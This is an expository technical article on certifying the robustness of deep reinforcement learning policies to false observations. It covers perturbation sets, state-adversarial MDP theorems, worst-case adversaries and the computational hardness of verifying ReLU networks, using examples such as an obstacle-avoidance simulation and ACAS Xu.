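# Provable robustness of deep reinforcement learning policies: why robust training has outrun proof

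## What a proof of robustness would have to say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. Such networks play video games, control simulated robots and steer vehicles through crowds of pedestrians. A small change to the input can change the action they choose, just as it can change the label that an image network gives a photograph. Sensor noise may produce such a change, and an attacker can compute one deliberately. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite a case in which altered inputs made an autonomous vehicle swerve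 into another lane.

Developers can train a network against disturbances and then attack it to see whether it holds up, or they can try to prove that no disturbance up to a stated size will make it fail. Everett and colleagues wrote that many techniques yield networks that withstand tests, but "it remains difficult to synthesize a provably robust neural network". They therefore took an already trained network, computed how far its outputs could move when its inputs moved, and took this into account when choosing actions. Everett (2021) repeated the claim about difficulty almost word for word in *Neural Network Verification in Control*. How far the claim holds depends on what "provably robust" means, and the phrase covers at least four different statements.

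### An agent and a misplaced obstacle

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$, here a neural network, turns an observation into an action. The return is the total discounted reward over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

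The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and follows its policy from then on. A deep Q-network estimates this value for each available action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. These estimates can be wrong, so a proved bound on the network's output does not necessarily bound the return the agent will collect.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple simulation that illustrates this. An agent moves towards a goal at a constant 1 metre per second, and a second agent acts as an obstacle. At each step, the first agent picks one of 11 evenly spaced heading changes, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It observes its own goal and the obstacle's position, velocity and radius. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for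 a collision, and 0 otherwise. If the sensors place the obstacle slightly to the left of its true position, the space ahead can look free. Going straight then has the highest Q-value, and the agent drives into the obstacle.

The error in that story lay entirely in the observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models such errors with an adversary that shows the policy a false state $\nu(s)$. The policy acts on the false state, but the environment carries on from the true state $s$. A gust of wind or a worn tyre changes what happens after an action, so a proof about false observations does not cover it.

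### How much error to allow

An adversary with no limits could hide the obstacle altogether, and no policy would survive that. Zhang and colleagues therefore confine the false state to a perturbation set $B(s)$, the collection of all observations that noise or an attacker may show in place of the true one. Most work takes a ball of radius $\epsilon$:

$$B_p(s,\epsilon) = \{\, s' : \|s' - s\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}$$

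The subscript $p$ sets the distance measure. With $p=\infty$, every entry of the observation may be off by up to $\epsilon$ at once. With $p=2$, the Euclidean length of the error vector may be at most $\epsilon$.

A single radius suits images because all pixels share a scale from 0 to 255, but a robot's observation mixes positions, angles, speeds and torques. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 means 10 centimetres for a position in metres and nearly 6 degrees for an angle in radians. If the position is recorded in centimetres, the same 0.1 means only a millimetre. Everett and colleagues give each entry its own limit, making $\epsilon$ a list of numbers. In the obstacle simulation, only the obstacle's two position coordinates have a limit above zero. Zhang and colleagues keep a single $\epsilon$ but first divide each entry by its standard deviation in data from an ordinary policy. This is convenient, but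 the radius then reflects how much a quantity varies in operation, which may have little to do with its sensor's accuracy.

Two guarantees at $\epsilon = 0.1$ may also cover very different adversaries, because $\epsilon$ can limit the perturbation at each step or over the whole episode. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary use the full $\epsilon$ at every step, while *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives it one budget for the whole episode. In Euclidean norm, an error of $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps adds up to $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$, so over 100 steps the per-step adversary has ten times the total budget of one limited to $\epsilon$ for the whole episode.

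Gaussian sensor noise has no largest value, so no finite ball contains all of it. Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of readings. That is reasonable for a single decision, but over 100 independent readings of one quantity, the chance that every reading falls inside the ball is below 1 per cent. A proof that assumes readings stay inside the ball no longer applies once one falls outside it.

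### Four statements worth proving

The narrowest statement is that no error in the perturbation set changes the action at a single observation, or $\pi(s+\delta) = \pi(s)$ for every error $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$. For each state, Wu and colleagues look for the largest radius $\epsilon$ at which this holds. Other researchers fix the radius and report the action certification rate, which is the share of steps in the tested episodes at which the action provably stays the same.

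For a robot with continuous actions, such as motor torques, requiring the action to stay exactly the same is too strict, so a useful proof bounds how much the action can change. Zhang and colleagues compute lower and upper limits on each component of the action over the whole perturbation set. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with actions scaled from −1 to 1, perturbations could change their robustly trained policy's action by at most 0.050 on average, measured in Euclidean distance. The computed bound for an ordinarily trained policy was 2.612, which rules out very little. The small bound is reassuring about the network, but it doesn't establish whether a change of 0.050 would topple the robot, because that depends on the robot's mechanics.

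A floor under the return addresses consequences. It is a number $\underline{J}$ such that the return of an episode from a given start stays at or above $\underline{J}$ whatever allowed errors the adversary picks during the episode. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the lowest acceptable value and searches for the largest deviation in the observation model that keeps the policy's value at or above it. This deviation is a change in the probabilities of different observations, not the distance between a true reading and a false one, but the guarantee has the same form.

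When chance affects the return, a proof must specify whether its lower bound applies to the average, a percentile or every possible outcome, a distinction Wu and colleagues make. Suppose each episode of the obstacle simulation ends at the goal, in a collision or when time runs out, and rewards are not discounted. Even a proved average return of 0.9, which is close to perfect, allows collisions in 8 per cent of episodes, because a collision lowers the return by only 1.25 compared with reaching the goal.

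Safety engineers usually want something wider still: the policy and its environment together, the closed loop, must stay out of trouble from every start in a whole set. Everett (2021) states this through reachable sets. Let $\mathcal{R}_t$ contain every state the closed loop can be in at time $t$, given any start in the set. The system passes if $\mathcal{R}_t$ never overlaps the forbidden states $\mathcal{A}_t$ and the last set lies entirely within the goal region $\mathcal{G}$:

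$$\mathcal{R}_N \subseteq \mathcal{G} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{R}_t \cap \mathcal{A}_t = \emptyset \ \text{ for all } t \le N$$

For the agent and the obstacle, this would mean that the agent reaches the goal by step $N$ without a collision from any starting position in, say, a ten-metre square. Proving this requires a model of how the obstacle moves, whereas proving that an action stays unchanged requires only the network's weights.

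Each of the four statements covers more than the one before, but they do not form a chain of implications. If the action provably stays the same at every step of an episode, the episode stays the same and so does its return. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for the game Pong, where they certified 100 per cent of the actions in their tests, but it holds only for the specific starts they tested. The inference fails at 99 per cent, because a single uncertified step may send the agent into states that the test never visited, where the certificates from the original path do not apply. Conversely, a policy can change its action often and still keep a high return if the alternatives are about as good.

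Image classification needs only the narrowest statement, that the label stays the same under every allowed change to the input. Control needs a lower bound on the return or a proof that the closed loop is safe, and statements about single actions matter mostly as steps toward those. Judged by the narrowest statement, the claim of Everett and colleagues was already too pessimistic for Pong in 2020, at least on the episodes that Zhang and colleagues tested. Closed-loop safety from a whole set of starting states is much harder to prove.

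### Limits from above and from below

Ideally, one would know the worst-case return, which is the lowest return that any allowed sequence of errors can cause. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible, but one can find upper and lower bounds on it.

$$\text{certified floor} \;\le\; \text{worst-case return} \;\le\; \text{return under a particular attack}$$

The right-hand side holds because the worst adversary could choose any particular attack, so it can do at least as much damage. The attack reward, which is the return under a particular attack, can therefore never be lower than the policy's worst-case return, and it can be much higher. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on an ordinarily trained policy for a simulated inverted pendulum. Under four of them the average return stayed at 1,000, the same as without an attack, but under the other it fell to 92. A developer who had tried only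 those four would have reported a flawless policy. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count only the lowest result, which is the right rule, though a sixth attack could lower it further.

The left-hand side comes from a certificate, a proved statement that holds for every perturbation in the set under stated assumptions. A certificate can be far too pessimistic, which is the opposite of an attack's weakness. Wu and colleagues plotted certified lower bounds on return alongside the returns under a standard attack that follows the network's gradients towards worse outcomes. The returns under attack never fell below the bounds. For some policies the two coincided over a wide range of $\epsilon$, so the worst case there is known. Other policies had the same return under attack but enormously different certified bounds. In those cases, the numbers alone don't show whether the policy with the lower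 bound is fragile or just hard to analyse.

The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if they refer to the same policy, perturbation set and starting states. Wu and colleagues certify versions of each policy that average over added noise, so a lower bound for such a version does not apply to the original network.

A reachable set estimated from simulated runs may be too small, since sampling can miss states the system can reach. The methods that Everett (2021) describes produce sets that contain every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones too.

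Program verification uses the terms "sound" and "complete" to describe a verifier, the software that produces certificates. A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it always decides whether a policy is robust. Everett and colleagues note that practical verifiers tend to be sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return no verdict. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, gives the usual reason. The verifier replaces the network's true range of outputs with a larger range that is easier to compute, and this larger range may include a failure that the network would never produce, so the verifier can't tell whether the failure is real. An attack, by contrast, finds only real failures but can miss some, so finding none doesn't prove that the policy is robust.

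A verifier that is sound on paper can still give false guarantees once implemented. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest between verifiers, includes a benchmark in which every network violates its specification, in some cases at points deliberately chosen to be hard for standard attacks to find. A verifier that certifies any of these networks probably contains a bug. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) raises a separate concern, that verifiers analyze a full-precision network while the deployed one rounds differently.

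### Why a classifier's certificate is not enough

Everett and colleagues list three differences between certifying a classifier and certifying a policy.

A verifier for images reports whether a decision is sensitive to small errors, and an operator can set a doubtful photograph aside. The agent in the obstacle simulation cannot stop. It must move at 1 metre per second along one of eleven headings, so a warning that its preferred heading is unreliable does not tell it where to go instead. Everett and colleagues therefore built a method that compares the worst cases of all available actions while the agent is running.

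Some wrong actions also do more harm than others, whereas training usually penalises a classifier equally for every wrong label. In the simulation, neighbouring headings are 6 degrees apart. Swapping one for the next is harmless in open space but may cause a collision beside the obstacle. A test for unchanged actions counts both swaps as failures, so it is too strict for control in this respect, though too weak in others. Comparing the actions' Q-values distinguishes the two cases if the network has learned those values well.

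The last difference is that an agent's actions affect its later inputs. Misreading one photograph does not change the next, whereas a wrong turn puts the agent somewhere else, with new observations and perhaps fewer good options. Everett and colleagues suspect that even very cautious actions can lead an agent into situations far from anything in its training. This feedback also makes proofs harder, because slack in the bounds on the network's output accumulates from one step to the next (Everett, 2021). Everett and colleagues use the Q-value to summarise the future, which they call a first step. It is only a partial one, because a network trained on clean observations estimates what happens if the agent sees correctly from the next step on, but an adversary who misplaces the obstacle now can misplace it again a moment later.

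## Theorems on the best policy when observations can be false

Zhang and colleagues added an adversary to the ordinary Markov decision process and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. At every step, the adversary can give the policy a false observation from the perturbation set $B(s)$. It sees the true state, knows the policy and tries to make the return as low as possible.

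An older model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), also hides the true state, but it fixes the probability of each observation in advance. This makes it suitable for modeling a camera in fog, but not an opponent who studies the policy before deciding what to show it.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. Almost all of reinforcement learning relies on this result. Much of the result fails when observations can be false, though one useful part still holds.

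### Computing the worst adversary

Suppose the policy $\pi$ is fixed and memoryless, so that its action depends only on the current observation. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false observations, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. It follows that a worst adversary exists, that it needs neither memory nor randomness, and that it does the most possible damage from every state. The value $\tilde V(s)$ that the policy keeps against it satisfies

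$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr]$$

For each false observation $\hat s$, the right-hand side gives the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the adversary chooses the $\hat s$ with the lowest result. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the solution, because each pass is a contraction that multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.01 after roughly 920 passes.

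*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) extends the existence proof to an adversary who raises a separate safety cost instead of lowering the reward. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers attackers who can also alter the true state, the action or the reward, and shows that the best attack can be computed in polynomial time.

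In a small problem, researchers can compute a given policy's exact worst-case return, which leaves no gap between the certified lower bound and the return under the strongest attack. But each pass of the computation must visit every state and try every false observation. For video game screens or robot joint angles, researchers can only approximate the worst adversary, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case return.

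### Three states and two actions

Choosing a good policy is harder than evaluating one, and Zhang and colleagues show why with an example of three states arranged in a circle. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves to the next one. Staying gives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3 and 0 in state 1. Moving gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The adversary may show any of the three states in place of any other.

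Without an adversary, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, earning 1 at every step. The adversary shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in any other state. The agent then takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
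| Ordinary optimum, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The last four policies ignore what they see, so the adversary cannot affect them. Of the eight deterministic policies, the six that stay under some observations and move under others all fall to 0, because the adversary can always show an observation that triggers the wrong action. The other two, always staying and always moving, do worse than the coin flip from state 1, so no deterministic policy is at least as good as the coin flip from every state. A random policy that stays nine times in ten does better than the coin flip from all three starting states.

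No memoryless policy is best from every state either. Such a policy would have to match "always stay" from states 2 and 3 and earn 1 at every step. If it moved with any probability under some observation, the adversary would show it that observation and it would lose reward. It must therefore stay under every observation, but then it earns 0 from state 1, where the coin flip earns 50. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for several agents acting together.

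The 2020 theorems establish only that some SA-MDPs have no single memoryless policy that is best from every starting state; in others, a plain deterministic policy is best everywhere. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), which applies the SA-MDP to chatbot conversations, overstates these results when it cites them as showing that optimal policies must have memory or act at random, and that static guardrails therefore cannot guarantee robustness. Few developers need a policy that is best from every start, and the theorems do not rule out a policy with a respectable proven lower bound on its return. Even in the three-state example, staying nine times in ten guarantees a return of more than 60 from any start.

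### A bound on what the adversary can take

Zhang and colleagues also proved a guarantee that applies to every memoryless policy. If false observations barely change the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions, the adversary can take only a limited amount of value:

$$\max_s \bigl[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\bigr] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\bigr)$$

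$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the value without an adversary. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. If a policy with two actions turns left with probability 0.7 on the true observation and 0.6 on a false one, the distance is 0.1.

The bound is weak because $\alpha$ is large. For a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. No value can exceed 100 in that setting, so the bound is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005 in every state. For a deterministic policy, the distance is always 0 or 1, so the theorem either proves that the adversary causes no loss, because the action never changes, or limits the loss to 19,802, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 100.

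Only part of this slack comes from the proof. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step until the first wrong action and nothing afterwards. A policy that never errs on true observations has a value of 100. If false observations make it err with probability 0.01 at each step, its value falls to about 50. The theorem's bound on the loss is 198, about four times the actual loss, but a one-percentage-point increase in the error probability does halve the value. A much tighter bound would have to use facts about the environment, such as how easily the agent recovers from a mistake.

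The bound also limits only how much value a policy loses, not how much remains. The coin flip has a distance of 0 and a loss of 0, but it earns only half of what was available. The bound has mainly been used to guide training, since Zhang and colleagues turned the distance into a penalty that discourages a network from reacting to small changes. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, a 2025 paper on removing weights from policy networks, still bases its robustness bounds on the same distance.

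### What memory adds

An agent with memory can do far better in the three-state example. If it knows that it starts in state 1, it can move once and then stay, earning 1 at every step whatever the adversary shows it. This guarantees a value of 100, whereas the best memoryless policy can guarantee only about 60.7 from that state.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would also restore a policy that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same example to prove that it does not. On the first step, an agent that starts in state 1 must move to secure 100, and an agent that starts in state 2 must stay. If the adversary shows both agents the same observation, no single policy can do both.

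Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that this difficulty disappears once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. With finitely many states and actions, some policy with memory achieves the highest possible guarantee. For example, if all three starts are equally likely, the best policy is to stay forever, which gives an average of 66.7. This notion of a best policy is more practical because developers usually know roughly where their system will start.

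Memory also helps when observations carry some information. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, let the agent keep a set $M_t$ of all the true states it could be in. After acting, it works out which states it could have reached from $M_t$, and then discards those that the new observation $\hat s_{t+1}$ rules out:

$$M_{t+1} = \{\, s' : s' \text{ is reachable from some } s \in M_t \,\} \cap B(\hat s_{t+1})$$

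For example, a robot on a straight track might have a position sensor that can be off by up to 1 metre. If the sensor reads 5 metres, the true position is between 4 and 6. The robot then drives exactly 1 metre forward, which puts it between 5 and 7. If the sensor now reads 7.5, the position must also be between 6.5 and 8.5, so only 6.5 to 7 remains possible. The inconsistent readings reveal the adversary. A careful adversary would have shown 6 metres, which keeps the range at its full width. Sun and Zheng leave open how well an attacker could exploit or manipulate the agent's beliefs this way.

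The agent then picks the action whose worst Q-value over the set is highest. Beliefs and the worst-case choice both improved returns in a small navigation task with large perturbations and a gradient-based attack. Sun and Zheng's full method averaged a return of 176 over ten episodes, compared with 46 without the worst-case choice and −71 without beliefs.

These rewards were measured under attack, however, and the theory behind them is weak. The learning procedure is not guaranteed to converge to any policy, which Sun and Zheng attribute to the lack of a best policy in the SA-MDP. Their bound on the lost value is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$ times a measure of how sharply rewards and transitions vary between neighbouring states. The factor is 19,900 at a discount of 0.99, and the measure grows with the number of states. In large problems, computing the exact set $M_t$ also takes too much computation,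 so Sun and Zheng replace it with a few guesses from a neural network, with no guarantee that the true state is among them.

### The cost of finding the best defence

McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker responds. The best defence generally needs memory. Computing even an approximately best defence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The problem is NP-hard even for memoryless policies. This is because an agent facing an attacker with a fixed, known strategy must still solve a POMDP, and finding near-optimal policies for POMDPs was already known to be NP-hard. If the attacker can alter true states, actions and rewards but not observations, an optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time, at least when the agent otherwise sees the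 whole state and the attacker simply wants the lowest return. The difficulty of defence therefore comes from false observations, although the attacker's own problem remains easy when it can use them.

Hardness of this sort concerns the worst cases, and particular problems can be easy. McMahan and colleagues gave an agent 20 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava. Its best route scored 3. An attacker who could falsify the agent's position, but only in two unguarded areas near the corners, lowered the score to −100 by leading it into lava. The computed defence took a route between the two areas and still scored 3 under the strongest attack.

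Kaplowitz and colleagues present what they describe as the first algorithm for computing near-optimal policies with memory in an SA-MDP. It rewrites the problem as a game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only the observations, then tightens lower and upper bounds on the game's value until they almost meet. It outputs a policy and a proof that no adversary can push the policy's expected return below the lower bound. Everett and colleagues had called this task, known as certified synthesis, difficult for neural networks. The policy here, though, is a strategy computed over an explicit list of situations, and such lists grow fast. On randomly generated games, solving took about 1.5 seconds for 6 steps, 52 seconds for 8, and 37 minutes for 10.

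Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's usual start, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so false observations could not affect the agent. To make observations matter, they started the game at random from one of two similar screens that the adversary could swap. The agent's value was then 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both sides had memory, and about 0.759 when neither did. Memory can also help the adversary. In a hand-built two-step game, the agent's value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained memory, since the adversary could now choose its false observations based on the agent's earlier action.

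### If false observations never change the right action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, show that a best robust policy exists if every state in the perturbation set of $s$ has the same best action as $s$. This assumption removes the difficulty, because the ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action whatever the adversary shows it, and so is also the best robust policy. On this view, robustness doesn't require giving up performance, and the trade-offs that other researchers report are failures of training.

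The result is correct, but the assumption is far stronger than it looks. In the example of the agent and the obstacle, suppose the sensor can misplace the obstacle by up to 10 centimetres. If the obstacle moves from the agent's left to its right in steps of 10 centimetres, the assumption implies that no single step changes the best heading, so the best heading must be the same with the obstacle on the left, straight ahead and on the right. More generally, if steps no larger than $\epsilon$ can connect any two states, the assumption holds everywhere only if the same action is best in every state, in which case the agent doesn't need sensors.

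Li and colleagues accept that some states violate the assumption but argue that such states are very rare, with a total volume on the order of $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state. The estimate would be right if these states clustered around isolated points, but they usually lie along the border between regions where different actions are best. In a cube with sides of length 1 and a flat border across it, the states within $\epsilon = 0.01$ of the border fill 2 per cent of the volume in any number of dimensions, whereas $\epsilon^d$ would be $10^{-20}$ in ten dimensions.

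A single mistake near a border often does little harm, because the two actions are almost equally good there. But an adversary can make the obstacle appear slightly to the left, then slightly to the right, and keep the agent switching between actions until it is too late to turn. The volume of a region of states is also a poor guide to how often an agent visits it, especially when an adversary is steering the agent.

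The assumption is most plausible for video games. Changing each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 does not turn one genuine frame of Pong into another, so the right action can still be recovered from the altered frame. Sun and Zheng observe that most perturbed game frames are images the game could never produce, whereas a perturbed position in their navigation task is usually another valid position. Likewise, for robots that rely on measured positions and speeds, a perturbed measurement is usually another valid one.

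A follow-up paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), makes the assumption true by definition by removing from each perturbation set every false observation that would change the best action. It claims that the difference from the original SA-MDP is negligible in complex tasks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same restricted adversary. A guarantee against that adversary does not cover the kind of sensor error that causes collisions, such as placing an obstacle on the wrong side of the agent.

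The 2024 paper's explanation of why ordinary training misses the robust optimum is more useful, and it holds however rare the exceptions are. Standard Q-learning reduces the average error of the network's value estimates. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which that average can be arbitrarily small while almost every state has a harmful false observation within reach. For example, suppose a state is a single number between 0 and 1, $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the network has 50 errors, spaced 0.02 apart and each 0.00001 wide. The network is wrong in only 0.05 per cent of states and plays almost perfectly on true observations, yet every state lies within 0.01 of an error. In Li and colleagues' construction, keeping the largest error small, instead of the average, confines the vulnerable states to a narrow band around the border between actions.

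## Why checking a trained network is hard

The narrowest claim about robustness is that no allowed error changes the action at a single observation. Even this can take a lot of computation to prove, because the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Suppose a deep Q-network gives action $a^*$ the highest value at observation $s$. Another action $a$ can replace it only if some allowed observation pushes the gap between their values down to zero or below. A verifier therefore has to find the smallest gap:

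$$m_a = \min_{s' \in B(s)} \bigl[\,Q(s',a^*) - Q(s',a)\,\bigr]$$

If $m_a$ is positive for every alternative action, the policy's choice provably stays the same. The agent in the obstacle simulation has 11 headings, so checking each decision requires ten minimisations, one for each alternative. For continuous actions, Everett's 2021 tutorial replaces the gap with a single network output. Minimising and then maximising a motor's torque over the perturbation set gives the lowest and highest torque that a false observation can cause.

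An attack usually uses gradient descent to find an observation with a small gap. That gap is only an upper limit on $m_a$, and a certificate needs a lower limit. The attack cannot provide one because the gap is not a convex function of the observation. It can have many local minima, and finding one does not show how low the others are.

### Units that switch on and off

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using learned weights, and adds a constant to get $z$. It outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of this function, $\max(0,z)$, is two straight lines that meet at zero.

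If a verifier knew which of the two lines applied to each unit, the whole network would reduce to one linear function, and standard linear programming software would find the minimum quickly. This is easy to establish for many units. A unit is always on if the lower and upper limits on $z$ over the perturbation set are both positive, and always off if both are negative. Everett and colleagues call a unit undecided if its lower limit is negative and its upper limit is positive. With $k$ undecided units, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off, each with its own linear problem. Ten undecided units give at most 1,024 problems, and 300 give at most about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

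Many of these combinations never occur. For example, two units that compute the same thing are always on or off together. Having few inputs also rules out many combinations. If 300 units formed a single layer over five inputs, each unit would switch along a flat boundary, and 300 flat boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 20 billion regions. That is still a lot of linear problems, but far fewer than $10^{90}$. Deeper networks can have more regions.

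### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that their version of the verification problem, deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits, is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed input by running it through the network, but finding one that meets the limits is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with no known algorithm that is fast in every case.

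A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Katz and colleagues turn each variable into an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not $x$" becomes $1-x$. A clause with the three parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes a ReLU calculation:

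$$y = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. It then adds up these results, so with $n$ clauses the sum reaches $n$ only if every clause is true. A method that could quickly decide whether any network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

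The proof must exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, each of a clause's three parts is also 0.5, so they add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as satisfied. Katz and colleagues add units meant to exclude such inputs, but their formula as printed still admits 0.5. The theorem still holds because a different condition excludes them. On the interval from 0 to 1, $x - \max(0, 2x-1) = 0$ is true only at 0 and 1.

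*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that even an approximate answer, which would often be good enough, can be hard to compute. Let $r_0$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, and let $r$ be the radius that an algorithm certifies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio $r_0/r$ much below $\ln n$ for every network with $n$ units, and $\ln n$ is about 9 for 10,000 units. The theorem measures a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to all input entries, so it does not directly cover the more common case with a separate limit on each entry.

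Both theorems concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. The networks in the first proof have one input for each variable of a puzzle and weights set by hand to encode its clauses, and there is little reason to expect training to produce anything like them. The theorems don't rule out a fast method for every network people actually train, though they don't show that one exists. On small networks where Reluplex could find the exact $r_0$, Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of it, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

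### Three hundred units in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on the policy of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid mid-air collisions by advising whether to hold course or turn left or right, and how sharply. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. A set of 45 networks approximates the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier specialised verifiers had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

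Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts from values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units often tightened the limits enough to settle all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple test questions in at most 93 seconds each, while Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three with a limit of four hours per question.

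The realistic questions took much longer to answer. One property requires a favourable score for "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Proving it for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

Katz and colleagues also picked five inputs to one network and tested whether errors of up to $\delta$ in each entry could change the advice. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours at $\delta = 0.1$. A larger perturbation set usually leaves more units undecided, so the errors that matter most also take the longest to check.

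### A robust policy that is hard to certify

Faster methods compute a lower bound on the minimum instead of its exact value. A small example shows how they can fail. The observation is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, and two hidden units both compute $h_1 = h_2 = \max(0,x)$. The gap between the Q-values of two actions is $0.25 + h_1 - h_2$. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel, the gap is always 0.25 and the action never changes.

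Interval bound propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit from the limits of the previous layer. Here both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so its lower limit on the gap is $0.25 + 0 - 1 = -0.75$. The gap can't be that low, because $h_1$ is never 0 when $h_2$ is 1, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same $x$.

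The triangle relaxation keeps that record. It is a convex relaxation that replaces the bent graph of each undecided unit with the smallest convex region around it. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the region is a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, $z$ is $x$, and the triangle has corners at $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At $x=0$ it allows any $h$ from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0. Linear programming can therefore set $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 0.5 and get a gap of −0.25.

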